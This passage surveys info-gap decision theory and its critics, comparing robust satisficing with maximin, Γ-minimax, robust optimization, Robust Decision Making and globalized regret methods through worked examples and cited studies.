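In *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, Matthias Troffaes and John Paul Gosling give conditions under which the two methods are sure to choose the same option. They use a more general version of Wald's rule called Γ-minimax, in which the analyst has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For each option, the analyst finds the highest expected loss under any distribution in the set, and picks the option where it is lowest. If the set contains every distribution confined to U(h), the highest expected loss is the worst loss in U(h), and the rule reduces to ordinary minimax, which is maximin stated for losses.

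Let L*(h) be the lowest worst-case loss that any option achieves at horizon h. The info-gap solution and the Γ-minimax solution at h coincide if two conditions hold:

- The largest loss the decision maker will accept equals L*(h).
- L* starts to rise immediately beyond h.

Troffaes and Gosling give an example of what can go wrong without each condition. Suppose two options have worst losses of 1 and 2 at h = 1, and both losses jump above 4 once h exceeds 1. If the decision maker will accept a loss of up to 3, both options have a robustness of 1 and info-gap theory cannot separate them, although the first is always better by 1. Γ-minimax picks the first, and Troffaes and Gosling think any reasonable person would agree.

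In Troffaes and Gosling's other example, one option has a worst loss of 0 up to h = 1 and the other up to h = 2. Γ-minimax at h = 1 ranks them equally. Info-gap theory with an acceptable loss of 0 ranks the second option higher, and here they agree with info-gap theory.

They also relate info-gap theory to "maximality", a weaker standard than Γ-minimax. An option is maximal if no other option has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set. If L* rises throughout the range from 0 to h, every option that info-gap theory selects for an acceptable loss between L*(0) and L*(h) is maximal at h. For example, at h = 0.50, option A does better than option B for high values of u and worse for low ones, so both are maximal. Robust satisficing with a requirement of 140 picks A and maximin picks B, so both rules pick a maximal option.

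Troffaes and Gosling consider how many animals to test for disease in an imported herd of 250 when the probability that an animal is infected is highly uncertain. If the acceptable expected cost is 3 million units, the most robust choice is to test 10 animals, which keeps the expected cost acceptable for any infection probability up to about 0.0015. At that horizon, the maximal choices are to test any number from 1 to 10, so the info-gap choice is the most thorough of them.

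Their result differs from Sniedovich's because they "change neither variables nor loss function". They keep the original losses, as Ben-Haim does, and still find that the two methods usually agree once the horizon and the requirement correspond.

### Solving info-gap problems with robust optimization

Robust optimization is a branch of mathematics for finding the best decision whose constraints hold for every value in a given set. Engineers now use its methods to solve info-gap problems. In *Robust Operation of Distribution Networks*, Xiong, Boskos and colleagues (2026) plan how to run a local electricity network when solar output and demand are uncertain. The operator first schedules generators, batteries and trade with the main grid, and can make corrections once it knows the actual output and demand. The aim is to withstand as much uncertainty as possible while keeping total cost within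 a fixed budget.

Xiong and colleagues describe info-gap theory as a "fundamentally different philosophy" from robust optimization, but they also prove that their problem is equivalent to a family of robust optimization problems. For each level of uncertainty α, they compute the lowest worst-case cost, and the solution is the largest α at which this cost stays within the budget. Larger values of α normally bring larger uncertainty sets and higher costs, so they can find the solution by repeatedly narrowing an interval. Sniedovich proposed the same search, and Xiong and colleagues make it efficient for a large problem by reusing part of the calculation from one value of α to the next.

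They also observe that the set of uncertain values depends on a decision, because the optimization chooses α. Sniedovich's theorem uses the same device when it makes h part of the decision. However, their α is a confidence level between 0 and 1 that they construct from information about probability distributions, whereas Ben-Haim's horizon is unbounded. The paper is therefore better evidence about how to compute robustness than about how to decide without probabilities.

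Other researchers have arrived at the same structure without using info-gap theory. *Strengthened and Faster Linear Approximation to Joint Chance Constraints with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2024) maximizes the radius of a set of probability distributions subject to a limit on cost. It recommends this over fixing the radius and minimizing the risk of violating the constraints, because maximizing the radius is generally easier to compute and gave slightly more robust results on new data.

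### How much of the theory was new

Wald's maximin rule works without probabilities, and by 2006 it had been a standard part of decision theory for more than half a century. Ben-Haim was therefore wrong to claim, in the 2006 edition of his book, that info-gap theory is "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty" because it represents uncertainty as an information gap instead of a probability. Ivan Hlaváček and colleagues had already judged in 2004 that worst-case methods make up a substantial part of info-gap theory.

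The robustness curve is also a familiar kind of object. Sniedovich identifies it as a Pareto frontier, meaning that along it one can't improve the guaranteed outcome without shrinking the horizon over which the guarantee holds. Solving an ordinary maximin problem at every horizon produces the same frontier.

By 2010 Ben-Haim was making a more modest claim. In passages that *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) reproduces, he describes the theory as related to minimax methods but different from them, because it lets people select a policy without specifying how wrong their model is. This claim is defensible, since many people know what they need much better than they know how wrong their estimate could be, so it makes sense for them to fix the requirement and solve for the horizon. That is a useful way to pose a problem, but hardly a new theory of uncertainty.

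Being a case of maximin is not in itself a defect, and Sniedovich regards Wald's rule as well established and central to the study of robustness. His theorem refutes a claim about info-gap theory's novelty. He needs his other argument, that the analysis is local, to show that the theory gives bad advice under severe uncertainty.

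## Whether robustness around one estimate suits deep uncertainty

Robustness depends only on the distance from the estimate to the nearest value where the decision fails, so values farther away don't affect it. Sniedovich argues that this makes the analysis local, and therefore wrong for the problems info-gap theory is meant to solve. In *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012), he calls such a measure "utterly unsuitable" when the range of possible values is vast, the estimate is poor and there is no information about likelihoods.

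Some researchers who apply the method also describe it as local, so the dispute is over whether that matters. Roach, Kapelan and colleagues (2016) chose the two methods in *Comparison of robust optimization and info-gap methods for water resource management* mainly to contrast a local assessment of robustness with a global one.

### What lies beyond the first failure

Options A and B pay 2u and 100 + u/2, and the estimate of u is 100. Now add an option C, which pays 130 for every value of u except those strictly between 50 and 60, where it pays nothing. With a requirement of 120, the three options compare as follows:

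| Option | Values of u at which it fails | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| A | below 60 | 0.40 |
| B | below 40 | 0.60 |
| C | between 50 and 60 | 0.40 |

Robust satisficing selects B, even though B fails at every value below 40 and C fails only in a band 10 units wide. C's robustness is 0.40 because any larger horizon includes values just under 60, where C fails. How C performs below the band does not affect its robustness. Sniedovich calls the area beyond the first failure a "No Man's Land".

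The comparison between A and C is more awkward for the theory, because they have the same robustness even though C meets the requirement wherever A does, and also at every value up to 50. C is therefore at least as likely to succeed, whatever the probability distribution. An option that succeeds everywhere another does must be at least as robust, so robustness never ranks two such options in the wrong order. But they can tie, so an analyst should check separately whether one option succeeds everywhere the other does and in more cases besides.

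B and C are harder to compare, because B succeeds when u is between 50 and 60 and C succeeds when u is below 40. The proxy theorems do not help, because neither option's set of successful values contains the other's and C's payoff does not consistently rise or fall as u rises. C is more likely to succeed than B exactly when u is more likely to be below 40 than between 50 and 60, and an info-gap model contains no information about which range is more likely.

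Robustness also stays the same when the complete region of uncertainty grows. If u must lie between 0 and 200, B fails on a fifth of the range and C on a twentieth. If u can be anything from −1,000 to 1,000, B fails on 52 percent of the range and C on half a percent. In both cases, B's robustness is 0.60 and C's is 0.40. The region affects robustness only if it excludes the failure nearest the estimate. If u could not fall below 40, for example, B would never fail and its robustness would be unlimited.

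*Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* calls this invariance absurd, which seems too strong. If a beam can carry any load up to twice the forecast, it can do so however heavy the loads might get, and that is useful to know. Robustness correctly measures how large an error is certain to be harmless. It does not measure how well an option performs across everything that might happen, though B's higher figure is easy to misread that way.

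### How much depends on the estimate

Sniedovich argues that the theory's users face a dilemma. If the estimate is a wild guess, they have no reason to expect the true value to be near it, so examining only the surrounding values makes little sense. If the true value probably is near the estimate, the uncertainty is not severe. He compares the method to a treasure hunt that concentrates on downtown Melbourne when the treasure could be anywhere in Australia.

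The choice between B and C shows how much can depend on the estimate. These are their robustness values at a requirement of 120 for five different estimates of u:

| Estimate | Robustness of B | Robustness of C |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 55 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 45 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.67 |

At an estimate of 55, C has no robustness because it misses the requirement even if the estimate is right. At an estimate of 30, B has no robustness for the same reason, and C is the clear choice, although the options are the same in every row.

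However, the estimate has to move a long way to produce these changes. At an estimate of 100, C is safe against errors of up to 40 units, and its robustness reaches zero only when the estimate has moved by 40. More generally, if error is a distance in fixed units, moving the estimate cannot reduce an option's robustness by more than the size of the move. Sniedovich gives an example, by his student Daphne Do, in which a slight shift of the estimate removes all of one option's robustness and leaves another's unchanged. That can happen only if the first option's robustness was already no larger than the shift.

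An option with a large safe distance is therefore also protected against a poor estimate, as long as that distance exceeds the estimate's possible error. Ben-Haim defends info-gap theory in much the same way.

### Judging whether robustness is large

Ben-Haim replied to Sniedovich's article in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*. He argues that starting from a model does not make a theory local, because the analysis measures how much error in the model a decision can tolerate. If the decision tolerates only small errors, the analyst can be confident only near the model, but if it tolerates large ones, confidence is justified "over a wide domain of deviation from the models".

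He also explains why an analyst might not want to start from the complete region of uncertainty. As he argues in his case against maximin, people often do not know how extreme an event could be, for example when a new species enters an ecosystem. They could include everything the laws of science allow, but planning for the worst case in so large a set may lead to uselessly cautious decisions.

In 1999 Ben-Haim had also stressed that the sets U(h) expand without limit, so the analysis is not confined in advance to any neighbourhood. Sniedovich answers that an unlimited range makes matters worse, since any finite safe interval is a negligible part of an infinite line. This objection goes too far, because it would make a robustness of 10,000 as worthless as one of 0.1.

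Ben-Haim's reply is weak because it leaves the analyst to judge what counts as "large". B can withstand an error of 60 percent. An error of that size would be enormous for the weight of a machined part, but unsurprising in a forecast of the oil price twenty years ahead. Anyone who calls a robustness of 0.60 large is assuming that larger errors are implausible, and nothing in the info-gap model supports that assumption.

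This judgement does not require a full probability distribution, but it is still a judgement about likelihood. An analyst who thinks there is at least a 90 percent chance that the error is within 60 percent can conclude that B has at least a 90 percent chance of meeting the requirement.

Some users of the theory have added such a judgement themselves. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* quotes a 2009 paper on flood risk in which Jim Hall and Harvey assume that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. In a 2010 paper, Hine and Hall assume that the true value will "to some extent be clustered" around the estimate. Sniedovich objects that neither assumption appears in Ben-Haim's books, and regards both as attempts to repair the theory.

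Even the stronger of these assumptions does not settle the choice between B and C. Suppose the probabilities follow a bell curve centred on 100. With a standard deviation of 30, B has a 2.3 percent chance of failing and C a 4.3 percent chance. With a standard deviation of 60, the chances are 15.9 percent for B and 5.0 percent for C. Values become less likely further from the estimate in both cases, but B is the better option in the first case and C in the second. To choose between them, the analyst needs to know how quickly the probabilities fall, which the assumption does not specify.

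In *Severe uncertainty and info‐gap decision theory*, Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) reviewed how ecologists use the method and raised four concerns: sensitivity to the initial estimate, the local nature of the analysis, arbitrary choices in the model of error and the "ad hoc introduction of notions of plausibility". They also found that ecologists applied the theory almost exclusively to uncertain parameters. Most ignored uncertainty about the structure of the model and about how parameters depend on each other, which can be just as severe. They advise ecologists not to use the theory as a default.

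### Testing options across many scenarios

Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND around 2000, starts from hundreds or thousands of possible futures rather than a single estimate. Analysts use a computer model to simulate how each option performs in these futures, then look for the conditions in which the option does badly. A robust option does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures.

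Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe an early example from 2000, in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two. The study went roughly as follows:

1. Robalino and Lempert built a model in which many different households and firms choose how to use energy, and their choices affect the economy.
2. They used data and theory to limit each uncertain parameter to a plausible range, and a search algorithm then picked 1,611 combinations of values to represent the whole space.
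3. They varied the five parameters that mattered most to the decision, and measured each policy's regret, which is how far it fell short of the best policy in that future.
4. They searched the full space for counterexamples to their conclusions.

They found that the combined policy can beat the tax alone when people's preferences differ and either the technologies become more profitable at scale or people learn about them by adopting them.

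This kind of test, applied to options B and C, can detect what info-gap robustness leaves out. With twenty scenarios at u = 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 195, B fails in four and C in one. But the result depends on which scenarios are used. With ten at 20, 40, 60 and so on up to 200, B fails once and C never fails, because no scenario falls inside the band where C pays nothing. An info-gap analysis cannot miss a failure this way, because its guarantee covers every value within the horizon.

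Mogensen and Thorstad discuss another problem with counting scenarios in detail. Advocates of Robust Decision Making favor the method because they distrust probabilities. But if they prefer an option because it succeeds in more futures, they need to measure how much of the space each group of futures occupies, and that measure behaves like a uniform probability distribution.

Analysts can instead count the probability distributions under which an option does acceptably well. Mogensen and Thorstad see a possible defence of this approach against the charge that it implicitly relies on probabilities over what it counts. If no single distribution is the correct one, the distributions are not rival possibilities, and a measure over them is not a probability. This defence fails when analysts count futures, because exactly one future will happen, so Mogensen and Thorstad find the charge "harder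 to evade" in that case.

Keynes found the same problem in the principle of indifference. Suppose u lies between 35 and 200. B fails on 3 percent of that range and C on 6 percent, so B seems safer. But if we describe the same quantity by 1/u, B fails on 15 percent of the range and C on 14 percent, so C seems safer.

Mogensen and Thorstad direct their objection at Robust Decision Making and set info-gap theory aside. The objection does not apply to calculating info-gap robustness, which involves measuring a distance rather than counting. But a similar difficulty arises when someone uses that distance to choose. A decision maker who prefers B to C because B's robustness is 0.60 and C's is 0.40 must care more about failures near the estimate than about failures far from it, and the obvious reason to do so is that the near ones seem more likely.

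*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) applied both methods to the same problem. It compared paths for greenhouse gas emissions when the climate system may change abruptly at an unknown threshold and people may learn about the threshold over time. According to Sniedovich's review of a 2011 draft, the study covered four strategies and 2,662 combinations of four uncertain quantities. It used a modified version of DICE-07, an economic model of climate change, in which a major Atlantic ocean current can collapse once carbon dioxide passes the threshold.

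The draft reported that the two methods reached "similar but not identical policy recommendations". Both represent uncertainty as a set of plausible futures and look for strategies whose results depend as little as possible on which future occurs. They differ in the order of their steps and in how they treat gains and losses and imprecise information about probabilities. Hall and colleagues also wrote that both methods summarize trade-offs for the decision maker to weigh, rather than strictly ranking the options. Sniedovich points out that this departs from Ben-Haim's instruction to choose the most robust option.

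Sniedovich also asks why anyone would use a local method on so small a problem, since a computer can check all 10,648 results (four strategies under 2,662 combinations). That is a fair question about this study, though the analyst would still have to decide how to weigh the results. The agreement between the methods is some evidence that a local analysis need not mislead. The threshold makes this problem a harder test than most, because outcomes can suddenly get much worse, but it is only one problem with four options.

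### Limiting the loss at every distance

The comparison with maximin showed that robust satisficing ignores how badly an option fails. This matters more for C, which yields nothing at u = 55, than for B, which still yields 115 at u = 30. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* treats this omission as a shortcut typical of practical decision rules.

In *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, Kurtz and van Parys (2026) propose a method that limits the loss at every distance from the estimate. They start from a prediction they call "wild", which is often accurate but has no useful bound on its error, and they regard such predictions as typical of modern machine learning. Ben-Haim's decision maker similarly has an estimate with no useful bound on its error.

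They take their sense of "satisficing" from a 2023 paper by Long, Sim and Zhou, and it differs from Ben-Haim's. In their sense, a decision must meet a cost target if the prediction is exactly right. If the prediction is wrong, the cost may exceed the target by at most some multiple of the error, and the best decision is the one with the smallest multiple. Ben-Haim's version requires the decision to meet its target everywhere up to the horizon ĥ, but doesn't limit how far it can miss the target beyond that.

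With a target payoff of 120 and u ranging from 0 to 200, B's worst shortfall is 0.2 per unit of error, A's is 1.2 and C's is almost 3. This version therefore distinguishes A from C, as info-gap robustness could not, and ranks C last within the band because its payoff there is zero. Kurtz and van Parys prove that, under common convexity assumptions, such a problem always has a solution that ordinary robust optimization would also produce for some fixed size of the uncertainty set.

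Their own method needs no target. For each horizon, it compares the payoff that an option guarantees with the best guarantee any option offers at that horizon. It then picks the option whose largest gap is smallest. These are the gaps for A, B and C:

| Horizon | Gap for A | Gap for B | Gap for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 70 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 25 | 0 | 125 |
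| 1.00 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

For errors of up to 100 percent, the largest gap is 100 for A, 50 for B and almost 130 for C (just beyond a horizon of 0.40). The method therefore picks B, because at any horizon in that range B's guaranteed result is at most 50 below the best available.

Kurtz and van Parys tested the new method on choosing how much of each of 50 items to buy to minimize the total cost when the items' costs are uncertain. With normally distributed costs, ordinary robust optimization performed best with uncertainty sets so small that they contained none of the test cases, so its guarantees never applied. This supports Sniedovich's point that the size of a guaranteed region can be a poor guide to performance outside it. The new method gave tighter guarantees than the alternatives across nearly all test cases. With heavy-tailed data, which contain a few extreme values, some versions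 of it performed worse in the worst case than most alternatives.

In these tests, the range of errors was set from data to cover 99 percent of the training cases. Under severe uncertainty there may be no such data, and the choice of range can change which option the method picks. If u could be any number, the method would pick C, because the guarantees of A and B fall without limit while C's never falls below zero. For unbounded problems, Kurtz and van Parys let the permitted gap grow with the error. If it grows in proportion to 1 + h, the method picks B again, even with no limit on u. They describe the choice of growth rate as a "design judgment" about how much extra loss is acceptable as predictions get worse.
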